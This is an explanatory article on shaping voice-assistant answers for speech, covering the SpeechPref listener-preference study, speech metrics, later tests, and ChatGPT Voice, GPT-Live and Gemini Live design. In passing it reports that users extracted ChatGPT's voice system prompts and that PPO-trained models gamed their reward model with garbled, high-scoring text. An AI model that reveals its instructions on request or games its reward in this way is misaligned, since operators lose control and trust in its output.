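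The researchers also tried adding five worked examples to the prompt, a method called in-context learning. To make the examples, they generated answers with the prompt, then edited them by hand to sound more colloquial and to remove anything that couldn't be read aloud. In one example, the user asks for three things a smartphone does better than a landline, and the answer names all three in an ordinary sentence. Three of the five examples end by asking whether the user would like to learn more, a pattern that also appears in the trained models' answers.

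### SpeechPref: 20,000 pairs for listeners to compare

A prompt includes only what its writers thought of, so Cho and colleagues collected listeners' preferences to learn what else they might want. The resulting dataset, SpeechPref, has about 20,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with a listener's preference.

To learn which features raters preferred, the researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in ways that matter for speech, such as length. They generated answers with three models (Falcon 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), four system prompts and three randomness settings. The simplest prompt only identified the model as a voice assistant, and the most detailed was a version of the prompt described above. These combinations gave 36 sources of answers, and the human-written answers from Dolly-15K were a 37th, making 666 possible pairings of sources.

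Raters heard the request and both answers, in random order, but never saw the text. They had to listen to the end before choosing. They could rate one answer significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other, and they gave a short reason for their choice. A rating of "negligibly better" counted as a tie.

Raters could mostly decide for themselves what made an answer suitable for a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. Some found this too open-ended, so the researchers gave them an optional list of criteria. They also admitted only raters whose first ten judgments agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own. Both steps probably made the data more consistent, but they may also have pulled the raters toward the researchers' existing ideas about good speech.

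Even so, listeners' choices are very different data from the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed, where answers with more bold text tended to win. Listeners can't hear bold text, so training a model on their choices doesn't reward how an answer looks, and it penalizes formatting that makes the speech worse.

### How the models learned from the choices

Cho and colleagues tried two methods of preference training. The older one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and produces a single score for how suitable the answer is for speech. The researchers made one by adding a scoring layer to a language model and training it on SpeechPref with this loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

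$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*<sub>c</sub> is the answer that the listener chose, and *y*<sub>r</sub> is the one that the listener rejected. The reward model's score is *r*, θ stands for the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (The formula in the paper has a misplaced bracket, which leaves the rejected answer's score outside σ. This is the standard form.)

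The loss depends only on the gap between the scores. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the gap is 1, σ turns that into 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push harder to change them.

With PPO, the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. However, the language model may learn to write answers that score well but aren't good. Cho and colleagues found that the highest-scoring versions of the model sometimes produced garbled text or gave every answer in the same pattern, so they had to read samples before deciding which version to keep.

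Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures the change in each answer's likelihood against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages the new model from drifting too far and forgetting how to answer questions. The researchers trained two open models, OLMo and Falcon. DPO did slightly better than PPO with OLMo, and the two methods tied with Falcon, so the main results use DPO.

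The study also combined training with prompting. The prompt and its five examples were present both during DPO training and when the model answered test questions.

### Four measures that a program can calculate

Listening tests are slow, so the researchers also used four automatic measures.

*Word count* is the average number of words in an answer.

*Flesch Reading Ease* scores a text by its sentence length and word length: 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). A higher score means easier text, and plain English usually scores 60 to 70. It measures how easy a text is to read, but Cho and colleagues cite research going back to 1948 that links it closely to how easy a text is to follow by ear.

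*Dependency depth* measures how complicated the sentences are. A grammar program links each word to the word it depends on, and the depth is the longest chain of links. In "The train costs twelve dollars", "twelve" depends on "dollars", which depends on "costs". A clause inside another clause makes the chain longer.

The count of *non-vocalizable characters* in an answer includes symbols such as asterisks and anything outside the basic ASCII character set. This measure is crude and can be too high or too low. The dollar sign in "$12.50" adds to the count, even though a good engine reads the price correctly, and so does the accented letter in "café". The numbering in a list adds nothing, because it consists of digits and full stops.

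### Results for OLMo, Falcon and GPT-4

The researchers trained OLMo 7B and Falcon 7B, both small open models, and tested prompts on GPT-4, which they couldn't train. The base versions in this table had only a one-line prompt calling the model a helpful, respectful and honest voice assistant:

| Model | Words | Reading ease | Dependency depth | Non-vocalizable characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, base | 211 | 51.1 | 6.64 | 9.19 |
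| OLMo, prompt | 141 | 53.6 | 6.61 | 5.92 |
| OLMo, prompt and examples | 109 | 49.0 | 7.22 | 3.27 |
| OLMo, DPO | 175 | 50.9 | 6.56 | 5.69 |
| OLMo, DPO with prompt and examples | 96 | 51.6 | 7.23 | 2.90 |
| Falcon, base | 45 | 49.7 | 6.71 | 0.50 |
| Falcon, prompt | 40 | 68.9 | 6.06 | 0.57 |
| Falcon, prompt and examples | 48 | 61.5 | 6.10 | 0.42 |
| Falcon, DPO | 41 | 65.4 | 6.38 | 0.34 |
| Falcon, DPO with prompt and examples | 51 | 69.5 | 6.52 | 0.82 |
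| GPT-4, base | 182 | 52.5 | 6.22 | 35.06 |
| GPT-4, prompt | 37 | 75.1 | 5.73 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, prompt and examples | 40 | 71.0 | 6.11 | 0.34 |

The prompt cut GPT-4's average answer from 182 words to 37, or from 73 seconds of speech to 15 at 150 words a minute. It also cut the non-vocalizable characters from 35 to less than one. GPT-4 could clearly write for speech already, but telling it that it was a voice assistant wasn't enough to make it do so.

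OLMo followed the same prompt less well, and training without the detailed prompt shortened its answers by only 17 percent. Combining the prompt with training cut their length by more than half, to 96 words, which is still longer than phone agent guides recommend.

The measures give mixed results on whether OLMo's sentences improved. Reading ease barely changed, and the sentences became more complicated when the prompt included examples. One possible reason is that a grammar program reads a bulleted list as a series of short fragments. When the model puts the same items into a spoken sentence, the program finds a longer chain of grammatical links, even though the sentence is probably better for the listener.

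Falcon is the most informative case for separating the effects of length and symbols. Its base answers were already short and nearly free of symbols. The combined method's answers were slightly longer and had a few more symbols, yet listeners preferred them. Something other than shorter length or fewer symbols must explain that preference, and the rise in reading ease from 50 to 70 suggests that simpler wording was part of it.

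#### What listeners preferred

For each comparison, listeners judged 60 pairs of answers to requests that the models hadn't seen in training. Every method beat the base model, by 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points. In the final published version, Cho and colleagues report that listeners preferred the combined method to the base model, or called it a tie, in 76.2 percent of comparisons on average. Because that figure includes ties, two equally good models could each score above 50 percent. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, each would score 60 percent.

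The combined method also beat prompting with examples, by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Raters' reasons and the researchers' reading of the Falcon answers suggest some reasons why. Among the pairs that the trained Falcon won, 37 percent involved a better follow-up question, 28 percent a more conversational tone, and 26 percent a more succinct answer. Only 12 percent involved the lack of a list. When asked whether motorhomes have bathrooms, for example, both versions said yes, and the winning one also offered more information.

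However, the follow-up questions could delay an answer. When someone asked for help avoiding credit card debt, the trained Falcon said it could offer some tips and asked if the user wanted to hear them. GPT-4, with the prompt and examples, gave three tips. A listener would have to ask Falcon twice to get the same help, so a short response doesn't always save time.

GPT-4 with the researchers' prompting won or tied 88.3 percent of its comparisons with the base version. It also beat the best trained Falcon by 10 points. Listeners often preferred GPT-4 because it gave a fuller answer, which is evidence against a simple rule that spoken answers should be as short as possible. When asked which country had once colonized Goa, Falcon replied only "Portugal", and GPT-4 won with a longer answer that added related information.

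Cho and colleagues still argue that prompting isn't enough. Even with the prompt and examples, 13.6 percent of GPT-4's answers contained a list or something that can't be spoken aloud, compared with 1.2 percent for the trained Falcon. GPT-4 did better on the character count, with 0.34 per answer to Falcon's 0.82. Numbered lists, which the character count misses, probably explain much of the disagreement between the two measures, and a few Falcon answers with many symbols could explain the rest. A developer who relied on the character count alone would have wrongly judged GPT-4 more reliable.

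They also warn that a prompt written to cover every case could weaken a model's reasoning. Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem in *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* by separating the reasoning from the wording.

### Weak points in the evidence

With only 60 pairs, a 10-point lead means that one model won about six more pairs than the other, which could easily happen by chance. By a rough calculation that counts each pair once, a lead has to reach about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The largest leads over the base models are well above that threshold. The extra gain from adding training to the prompt is below it for Falcon and borderline for OLMo, although the evidence is stronger because both results go in the same direction. GPT-4's 10-point lead over Falcon is also below the threshold.

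The researchers also filtered out requests for code, calculations and document summaries. That was reasonable for a study of voice assistants in 2024, but these requests are the most likely to produce tables and lists, and people now use voice products for them. The phone agents described earlier often answer from formatted documents, which this study excluded.

Every test ended after one answer. This matters most for the instruction to give a few steps and then ask a follow-up question, because no listener replied and heard the next steps. The question may sound considerate the first time but tiresome by the fifth turn. Single-answer tests also can't detect formatting that returns later in a conversation, which developers have reported.

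Nobody trained a comparison model on readers' choices between the same 20,000 pairs. Readers might also have preferred many of the simpler, friendlier answers. The study therefore shows that training on listeners' choices helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on the raters having listened.

### Later tests

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly came closer to answering that question in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026). They took 100 requests from a collection of real conversations with chat models, with two answers to each. One group read the answers and another heard them in a synthetic voice. About nine people in each group rated each answer from 1 to 100.

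Longer answers got higher ratings from both listeners and readers. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rise of 3.5 points when people listened and 4.9 when they read, which suggests that listening reduces the advantage of a long answer without reversing it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 survey, in which listeners complained about length, because the raters were answering different questions. Someone can think an answer goes on too long and still prefer it to one that leaves out something useful, as in the Goa example.

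Readers and listeners agreed on the better answer for only 53 of the 100 requests, which is close to chance. This alone doesn't show that they want different things, because people in the same group also disagreed a great deal. When Broukhim and colleagues randomly split each group's raters in half on a smaller set of requests, the two halves agreed on the winner only about 55 percent of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because half a group gives a noisier result than a whole one, but random disagreement could explain most of the low agreement between readers and listeners. The ratings themselves are better evidence of a difference, because a statistical model fitted them significantly better when it allowed the effect of listening to vary from one request to the next.

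Two of the largest disagreements show how this can happen. When someone asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts, by 82 points to 48, and listeners preferred the single fact, by 91 to 58. In another case, an answer recommending something to watch ran on into made-up dialogue. Readers rated it 68, against 66 for the other answer, but listeners, who couldn't skip the dialogue, rated it 34, against 75. A paragraph of invented dialogue is a much bigger nuisance than an asterisk, and the researchers picked both cases because they were extreme, so the cases don't show how often such reversals occur.

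In the experiment, one listener's ratings were a poor guide to what others would say, with a reliability of 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging the ratings of about nine listeners raised this to 0.81. People also tended to favor whichever answer they heard second, so researchers collecting data like SpeechPref need to vary the order, as Cho and colleagues did.

The claim that prompting and training work better together has some support from Japan. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, translated SpeechPref into Japanese, added two other sets of conversations, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model that listens to speech and answers in text. Another language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 3 means accurate but in a written style and 4 means natural spoken Japanese:

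| Version | Words | Non-vocalizable characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 326 | 13.5% | 2.91 |
| Prompt only | 66 | 3.7% | 2.94 |
| Training only | 302 | 12.7% | 2.97 |
| Prompt and training | 78 | 3.2% | 3.44 |

As with GPT-4, the prompt accounted for nearly all the shortening, but here the much shorter answers scored almost the same as the originals. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompt alone may cut too much, and that training teaches the model to give a more complete answer in a spoken style. Training improved the spoken answers, but the trained model's score on a test of written answers fell slightly, from 3.97 to 3.78.

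This evidence is limited because the spoken test had only 34 requests and the judge was a model reading text. A native speaker listened to the reference answers used for scoring, but no group of listeners compared the model's own answers.

Judges given audio instead of text still have the problem. *AudioJudge* (2025) looked at pairs of spoken answers of different lengths that people had rated as ties. All the audio models tested as judges tended to pick the longer answer. A developer who used such a judge to choose training data could end up teaching a voice assistant to talk too much, the fault Cho's listeners complained about most.

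Several companies now seem to have at least partly dealt with the length of spoken answers in their own products. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective interventions by language models, compares answers from the voice and text versions of four assistants. The typical voice answer was about a third as long as the text answer for Claude, and about a ninth as long for Gemini and Grok. GPT's answers were almost the same length in both, with a median of 113 words by voice and 118 in text.

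## ChatGPT Voice from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has built ChatGPT Voice in three ways. Standard voice, from 2023, was a cascaded system, and Advanced Voice was a speech-to-speech model. GPT-Live, which arrived in July 2026, holds the conversation and passes harder questions to a text model. Standard voice's speaking style seems to have come mostly from a system prompt. It's harder to tell where the later versions got theirs, because OpenAI has published plenty of advice for developers but very little about how it trained the models.

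### Standard voice and its system prompt

The text model behind Standard voice would write as it does in a chat window unless instructed otherwise. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, makes Markdown the default format for every answer unless something specifies a different one. It also says that a model can identify a voice conversation from a system message, which specifies whether the user has chosen Standard or Advanced.

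The Model Spec doesn't reproduce that message. Users have posted voice prompts extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 and in May 2024. OpenAI has not confirmed these texts, and a model pressed for its instructions can invent some. Still, three of their rules address the problems in the airport answer: no lists, replies of a sentence or two, and numbers written as words.

Like a filter, the ban on lists keeps hyphens and asterisks away from the speech engine, but it also makes the model connect the items, which a filter can't do. Instead of "Train. Thirty-five minutes. Taxi. Twenty-five minutes", the model has to write something like "the train takes thirty-five minutes, and a taxi is about ten minutes quicker". Read strictly, the rule might also discourage a helpful "first" and "second". Deepgram's sample prompt has the same ambiguity.

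Limiting responses to a sentence or two keeps them short, which the ban on lists does not do. The drawback is that the model has to guess which route matters most.

A speech engine can read "1984" as a year or a quantity. The language model can remove this ambiguity by writing the number as words. But the transcript then contains "twelve dollars and fifty cents" instead of "$12.50", and the words are slower to find on a page.

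Phone-agent developers use much the same rules as OpenAI, and in both cases the rules work only as well as the text model follows them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures on how often Standard voice broke them.

How Standard voice talked depended on the model behind it as well as the prompt, and OpenAI kept replacing that model. When OpenAI demonstrated Standard voice in July 2026, the model was GPT-5.5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. The update was an improvement for people reading in ChatGPT, but it should also have helped Standard voice without a change to its prompt.

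Other changes to the text models may have suited speech less well. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced what it calls teaser-style phrasing in GPT-5.3 Instant, giving "If you want…" as an example. Such an offer is clutter at the end of a long written answer, but after a short spoken one it can be how the listener learns there is more to hear.

### The Model Spec on voice

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, describes a single chapter on style that covers bullet points, code snippets and voice conversations. The October 2025 version has separate guidance for voice near the end, and its rules on content apply to both Standard and Advanced. Spoken answers should be conversational and a reasonable length for speech, and should not repeat what the user has just said.

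OpenAI illustrates this with pairs of good and bad answers:

| The user asks | Answer OpenAI wants | Answer OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Isn't Asteroids Deluxe much the same game as Asteroids? | Agrees that they're similar, then explains what makes the newer one feel different | Recites the game's maker, release date, features and reputation |
| How similar are humans and chimpanzees? | Three sentences, with no question at the end | A longer summary that ends by asking what the user likes best about chimpanzees |
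| Explain the causes of World War I in detail | Several paragraphs | Four sentences |
| What should I consider when planning a 30th birthday party? | Names a few topics and asks whether the user wants a detailed list | Goes through seven topics, with advice on each |

The World War I answer is the most surprising because it is about 180 words long, which takes more than a minute to say. That is roughly the average length of GPT-4's untuned answers in the study by Cho and colleagues, whose listeners found GPT-4 too wordy. OpenAI evidently wants the length of a spoken answer to fit the request, and here the user asked for detail.

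The rejected party answer is a bulleted list, but in its note OpenAI criticizes it only for overloading the user with detail. OpenAI doesn't criticize any answer in these examples for its formatting symbols. Perhaps it thought the problem too obvious to mention, or left it to the system message.

The preferred party answer covers the venue, the guest list, food and drinks, and decorations, then ends with a question about whether the user wants more. Someone who wanted a full list therefore has to ask twice, as with the small Falcon model that offered tips on credit card debt without giving any. OpenAI limits this habit by telling models not to add a follow-up question when the user has asked something clear and discrete. "What should I consider?" is also a fairly clear question, but it has many possible answers.

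All of this is evidence only of how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave. The voice rules on length are guidelines, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and a model can set them aside if the context suggests that the user wants something else. OpenAI also acknowledges in the document that its products don't yet fully match it.

### Advanced Voice: natural sound, written wording

Advanced Voice had no separate speech engine to read Markdown asterisks aloud as "star star". But a model can pause and stress words like a person and still use wording that nobody would use in conversation, because it learns much of its vocabulary, sentence structure and sense of a complete answer from text, including any written answers that a synthesizer read aloud for its training.

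The rejected answer about Asteroids Deluxe is a good example. The user had more or less asked for an opinion, but the answer opens like an encyclopedia entry, with the type of game, the company that made it and the year. A text filter would pass it unchanged because it contains no Markdown, and better pronunciation wouldn't help either.

OpenAI worked on sound and wording at different times. In March 2025, it updated Advanced Voice to give more concise answers, among other changes. OpenAI said its June 2025 update improved the voice's intonation, pauses, emphasis and emotional expression for paying users. It didn't mention shorter or simpler answers in the June notes, but it did report that the voice occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. A cascade is much less likely to have this fault.

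Some users complained that Advanced Voice talked too much. This fits the finding in *Not the Same Protector* that GPT's answers were almost as long by voice as in text. However, that study tested conversations in which the model might need to protect someone, where a longer answer is easier to justify than in casual conversation.

A speech-to-speech model can also read text too literally. A developer reported that gpt-realtime, one of the speech-to-speech models OpenAI offers for other companies' products, did this with web addresses. A caller is unlikely to remember a long address read out with every slash and hyphen, and would usually be better off with the site's name or a text message. The developer has to instruct the model to behave differently, because a single audio model has no separate text step where the address could be replaced before it is spoken, as a cascade does.

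### What OpenAI told developers to ask for

OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) covers gpt-realtime, and OpenAI has since published guidance for two successors, gpt-realtime-1.5 and gpt-realtime-2. These models are separate products from ChatGPT, but the guides show which parts of spoken style OpenAI still expected developers to specify in the prompt.

For gpt-realtime, the sample prompts simply set a length of two to three sentences per turn. For gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI advises against telling the model to "be concise" and suggests deciding how much detail each kind of reply needs:

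| Kind of reply | Suggested amount |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | One or two short sentences |
| Clarifying question | One question at a time |
| Result of a lookup | The result, then only the next useful action |
| Comparison of options | The main differences and tradeoffs, and whom each option suits |
| Troubleshooting | One step at a time, unless the user asks for the whole procedure |
| Transfer to a person | A brief reason and what will happen next |

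This would produce a better airport answer than a fixed limit. A person asking how to get there is partly comparing options, so the model could mention that the taxi suits someone in a hurry. Under a strict two-sentence rule, it might recommend only the train.

OpenAI also warns that gpt-realtime-2 follows instructions more literally than earlier models. In its example, a rule to always ask for confirmation can make an agent ask permission just to look up an order. Similarly, a rigid length rule could presumably make the model end a comparison after the second option.

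The length and tone rules in these samples don't mention Markdown. The guides spend far more effort on numbers. Developers who find that gpt-realtime blurs digits together can tell it to say each character of a code separately, with hyphens between them, and to repeat the number exactly. OpenAI shows a reply from before and after adding this rule:

```
Before:  55119765423
After:   5-5-1-1-1-9-7-6-5-4-2-3
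```

The second number has an extra 1. If the caller gave the same number both times, at least one reply in OpenAI's own examples of the rule is wrong. The examples still support reading digits separately, because a caller is much more likely to catch the mistake in the second version. For gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI adds that the agent should read an account number back before using it, and repeat the whole number if the caller corrects a digit.

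#### Rewording another model's answer

Some developers used gpt-realtime for speech and a stronger text model to generate the answers. OpenAI warns that text replies "are not automatically good for speech" and provides a prompt for rewording them. The voice model should give a short opening phrase, the main point in one sentence, up to three details, and a quick question. It should use no more than two sentences and say "$45.20" as "forty-five dollars and twenty cents".

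Fitting all of that into two sentences is difficult, and OpenAI's own example uses three. Without the prompt, the agent tells a customer that their credit card balance is positive at 32,323,232 AUD. With the prompt, it gives the balance in words, adds the date of the last payment, and asks whether this matches what the customer expected. It also replaces "positive" with "in your favor", which is a clear improvement. But the new reply has more than three times as many words and no longer mentions that the dollars are Australian.

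Some content, such as a verification procedure or legal terms, may need exact wording. OpenAI reports that the model is more likely to paraphrase or shorten a long passage when another program returns it as plain text. It suggests putting the passage in a labeled data field and adding a flag to make the model repeat it verbatim. Developers therefore have to know in advance which answers the model must not reword.

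### GPT-Live and its short starter prompt

Standard and Advanced Voice both took turns with the user. OpenAI says Advanced Voice could treat a short pause or background noise as the end of a turn, so it sometimes cut in at the wrong moment. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* describes removing the separate turn detector. GPT-Live is full duplex and decides many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or ask another model for help.

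This should make long answers less of a burden, because a listener who has heard enough can say "just the price" without waiting for a gap. It doesn't fully solve wordiness, though. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompting GPT-Live*, warns that the model may keep talking briefly after an interruption. Interrupting also only stops unwanted speech, so it doesn't help a listener who has no way of knowing that a reply left out the taxi.

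The guide's starter prompt is short. It gives the assistant a name and a calm, friendly manner, and asks it to be clear and direct. It then sets out:

- how often to make listening sounds such as "mm-hmm", which OpenAI calls backchannels;
- what to do when the user interrupts;
- which requests to send to a backend, the model or service that does the harder work.

It doesn't ban Markdown, lists, tables or symbols, and it sets no limit on length. An appendix of optional controls includes a length rule, which OpenAI recommends only for developers whose tests show answers that are too long or too short. The rule suggests one or two short sentences for routine questions, and one step at a time for troubleshooting. The same appendix has a rule for handling unclear names, dates and numbers. LiveKit and Deepgram, by contrast, put their limits on formatting and length in the main sample prompt.

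A likely explanation is that OpenAI has trained GPT-Live to speak conversationally, so developers no longer need to ask. The guide suggests this by telling them to describe the behavior they want and let the model choose its own wording for ordinary replies. It also treats register as adjustable. One sample prompt asks for contractions and familiar words, and another asks for complete sentences and precise vocabulary. Both tell the model to keep every fact.

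But this explanation may not fully hold, because the guide's more elaborate sample characters often have length limits. A brainstorming partner offers one idea in two short sentences, a skeptical debater uses at most two sentences, and a campfire storyteller tells two or three at a time. OpenAI apparently still finds such rules useful when a particular style matters.

GPT-Live may also receive instructions besides the starter prompt. The 2025 Model Spec says that OpenAI can insert its own system messages, and that developers may not know they exist or what they contain. One of these messages could ban lists, and a developer could not tell from the speech alone whether it did.

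OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch, describes the training data in general terms, as public internet material, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, and then covers safety tests. It doesn't explain how the model learned a spoken style, whether the people who rated its answers heard or read them, or whether anyone removed Markdown from text before converting it to speech for training. Cho and colleagues published their prompts, their training method and listeners' preferences for two small models, which is much more than OpenAI has disclosed about a product with a far larger audience.

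In OpenAI's own listening comparisons, which used matched conversations of five to ten minutes, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice. Conversations of this length are a more realistic test than single answers because a habit that seems charming at first has time to become annoying. The raters considered their overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and naturalness, but not how much they remembered or whether the answers were the right length. GPT-Live also changed the timing and intelligence of the replies, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of better wording.

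### How a backend answer becomes speech

GPT-Live often speaks information that another model found. At launch, ChatGPT used GPT-5.5 for this work. Developers can choose their own backend, and OpenAI recommends starting with a model called gpt-6-luna. For the airport question, delegation might work like this:

1. The user asks for the best way to the airport and what it costs.
2. GPT-Live's instructions list route planning as something the backend can do, so it produces a special marker that requests help. It may also tell the user that it is checking.
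3. The backend looks up the journey times and fares. It may also prepare a table for the user's screen.
4. GPT-Live receives the facts as plain text: "The train takes 35 minutes and costs $12.50. A taxi takes 25 minutes without traffic and costs $48."
5. GPT-Live puts this into its own words, perhaps "I'd take the train. It's about twelve fifty and gets you there in thirty-five minutes."

Markdown could get in at the fourth step. OpenAI tells developers to keep display Markdown, long tool output and large blocks of structured data in the backend, and to pass on only the relevant facts. Developers who run the backend themselves can have their software check or edit the result before GPT-Live receives it. If OpenAI runs the backend, the result can go straight to GPT-Live, so the developer has to rely on the backend's instructions to keep this material out.

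There is a second safeguard in the fifth step. OpenAI says that when software sends GPT-Live a result to say aloud, the model "is trained to paraphrase the text". A stray asterisk therefore doesn't go directly to a speech engine, as it would in a cascade. OpenAI discloses nothing more specific about how GPT-Live learned to word its speech. It also doesn't report how GPT-Live handles a full Markdown table, or how often its paraphrases lose or change a fact.

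Researchers have tested a separate verbalizer for this kind of rewording. OpenAI instead uses the model that is already speaking, and tells developers that a concise result doesn't need another model call to rewrite it. Skipping that call shortens the silence while the user waits.

GPT-Live accepts at most 500 tokens (words or parts of words) in one update. In ordinary English, that is very roughly 375 words, or two and a half minutes of speech. The limit keeps out long reports and large tables, but it doesn't make normal answers brief.

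Developers can send facts from the backend as background information, which GPT-Live keeps for later questions and doesn't have to say aloud. In the airport example, the taxi price could be sent this way. GPT-Live would recommend the train, and if the user then asked "What if I'm running late?", it could answer without another lookup. This is a better way to shorten an answer than discarding the details, but it helps only if the user thinks to ask.

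#### Moving an existing prompt to GPT-Live

OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* explains how to divide an older voice prompt in two. Its example is Rowan, an appointment assistant for a repair company. The original prompt tells Rowan to speak "calmly and briefly", gives a greeting, and explains how to check times and book a visit. The new voice prompt keeps the greeting and the manner of speaking, while the booking procedure moves to the backend. The backend returns the available times, the outcome or the next question, but doesn't speak to the caller.

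A single prompt may need to tell a model both to check several conditions in order and to avoid sounding like a checklist. Using two prompts removes this conflict, because the backend can work through a structured procedure while GPT-Live handles the speaking style. OpenAI points out that a short voice prompt can still ask for detailed spoken answers, so dividing the instructions doesn't have to make the assistant terse.

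When developers leave a cascade, a filter like Vapi's no longer has any text to clean before the caller hears it. GPT-Live replaces both the recognizer and the speech engine, and it can talk while the backend is still working. OpenAI notes that holding back a backend result won't stop all speech, and that a later correction can't remove words the caller has already heard. Developers who must check every reply need to delay the audio.

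GPT-Live may paraphrase even an opening greeting, and OpenAI recommends that developers control the audio playback themselves when the wording has to be exact. A recording may be safer for a legal notice at the start of a call.

### Text and cards on the screen

OpenAI gave GPT-Live visual cards for topics such as weather, stocks and sports. The cards appear during the conversation, so a phone can show details that the voice leaves out. A card is useful for a five-day forecast, for example, because the voice can mention that Thursday looks wet and the card can show the temperatures for the other days.

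According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, Live's replies also appear as text in the chat while it speaks them. Someone who misses a price can look back at it. But the text may not match the audio exactly, especially when people talk over each other or the conversation moves quickly, so the price shown may differ from the one spoken.

The running text repeats the spoken answer, so a detail left out of the speech, such as the taxi, is also missing from the transcript. A card can add information that would be tedious to hear. Researchers have taken this further with a model that writes structured text while it speaks, instead of relying on ready-made cards for common topics.

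OpenAI lets people talk to ChatGPT through a car's display system or with the phone locked, and tells drivers to avoid interacting with the device while the car is moving. A spoken answer that depends on an on-screen card would be incomplete for someone who isn't looking at the screen. OpenAI's public guidance for developers has no rule for making spoken answers more complete when nobody can see the screen, although software can send GPT-Live a summary of what the user is looking at.

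OpenAI uses the screen or typed text for the parts of a voice task that need precision. It requires users to review and approve actions that Live takes through plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, on the screen and doesn't accept spoken approval. When a user types an order number, OpenAI tells developers to send the exact text to the backend instead of relying on GPT-Live to recognize the number from speech.

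### The October 2026 Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from the Model Spec and reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI's reason is that the form of an answer should depend on each person's preferences, language and culture, and that feedback and context are the evidence for those preferences.

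The company kept some firmer rules, such as treating questions objectively. Users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just to please them. This is partly a matter of style, but a mistake here could mislead someone, which is more serious than boring them with a long answer.

It's unclear whether any of the 2025 examples for voice survived. The reasoning would apply to them too, since people differ in whether they prefer short spoken answers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi objects that OpenAI interpreted "style" very broadly, and removed or shortened sections on curiosity and love for humanity under that label. If OpenAI counted those as style, it could easily have removed a rule about the length of a party-planning answer.

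The new version has a section on using context carefully. Infobae describes an example in which the model helps someone compare job offers. It can use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption clear and lets them correct it. The same approach could work for speech. If a user keeps asking for more detail, a model might start giving longer answers and mention that it can go back to short ones.

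Relying on judgment has advantages over a fixed rule, because a person cooking dinner and a person preparing for an exam may want different answers to the same question. But it is harder for anyone outside OpenAI to check whether a model correctly guessed how much someone wanted to hear than to check whether its replies stay within two sentences. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new document, and that the company is exploring new training methods to teach its principles.

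### The retirement of Standard and Advanced

OpenAI plans to retire both Standard and Advanced voice on December 11, 2026. It will switch remaining users to Live, which now runs on GPT-Live-1.1, or on GPT-Live-1.1 Quip for free users and those on the cheapest paid plan. Advanced offers video and screen sharing on phones, but Live supports neither, so some users will lose these features unless OpenAI adds them to Live before then.

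The change also leaves users with fewer ways to adjust how ChatGPT speaks. Until now, someone who disliked Live's speaking style could choose Standard, where a text model composed the replies. ChatGPT's preset personalities don't currently apply to Live. Users can still ask for a different tone, pace or style, but only within a single conversation, so someone who always wants fuller explanations may have to ask for them each time.

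OpenAI has said that it aims to improve the depth and detail of Live's answers. Live's predecessor, Advanced Voice, drew complaints for talking too much. Short answers mainly disadvantage people who use voice to learn something or work through a problem, since they may need more than two sentences.

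## Gemini Live and Google's speech models

Gemini Live, Google's counterpart to ChatGPT Voice, is the part of the Gemini app where people talk with the assistant aloud. Google also offers its live voice models to developers, puts a related assistant on home speakers, and provides separate text-to-speech models. There is less public information about how Google gets these systems to word a spoken answer than there is for ChatGPT.

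### Gemini Live's move to native audio

Gemini Live now runs on Gemini 4 Live, which launched on December 2, 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live And Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). It is the latest in a line of models that produce speech directly. Android Authority (2025) reported that Google gave all Gemini Live users native audio output on November 12, 2025, after a limited rollout in October, and thought the model was probably a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

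Before that, Gemini Live presumably generated its answers as text and had a speech engine read them, since Google presented audio output as the new part. It may have been a full cascade or a hybrid like two of the agents in EVA-Bench, but formatted text could have reached the speech engine in either design.

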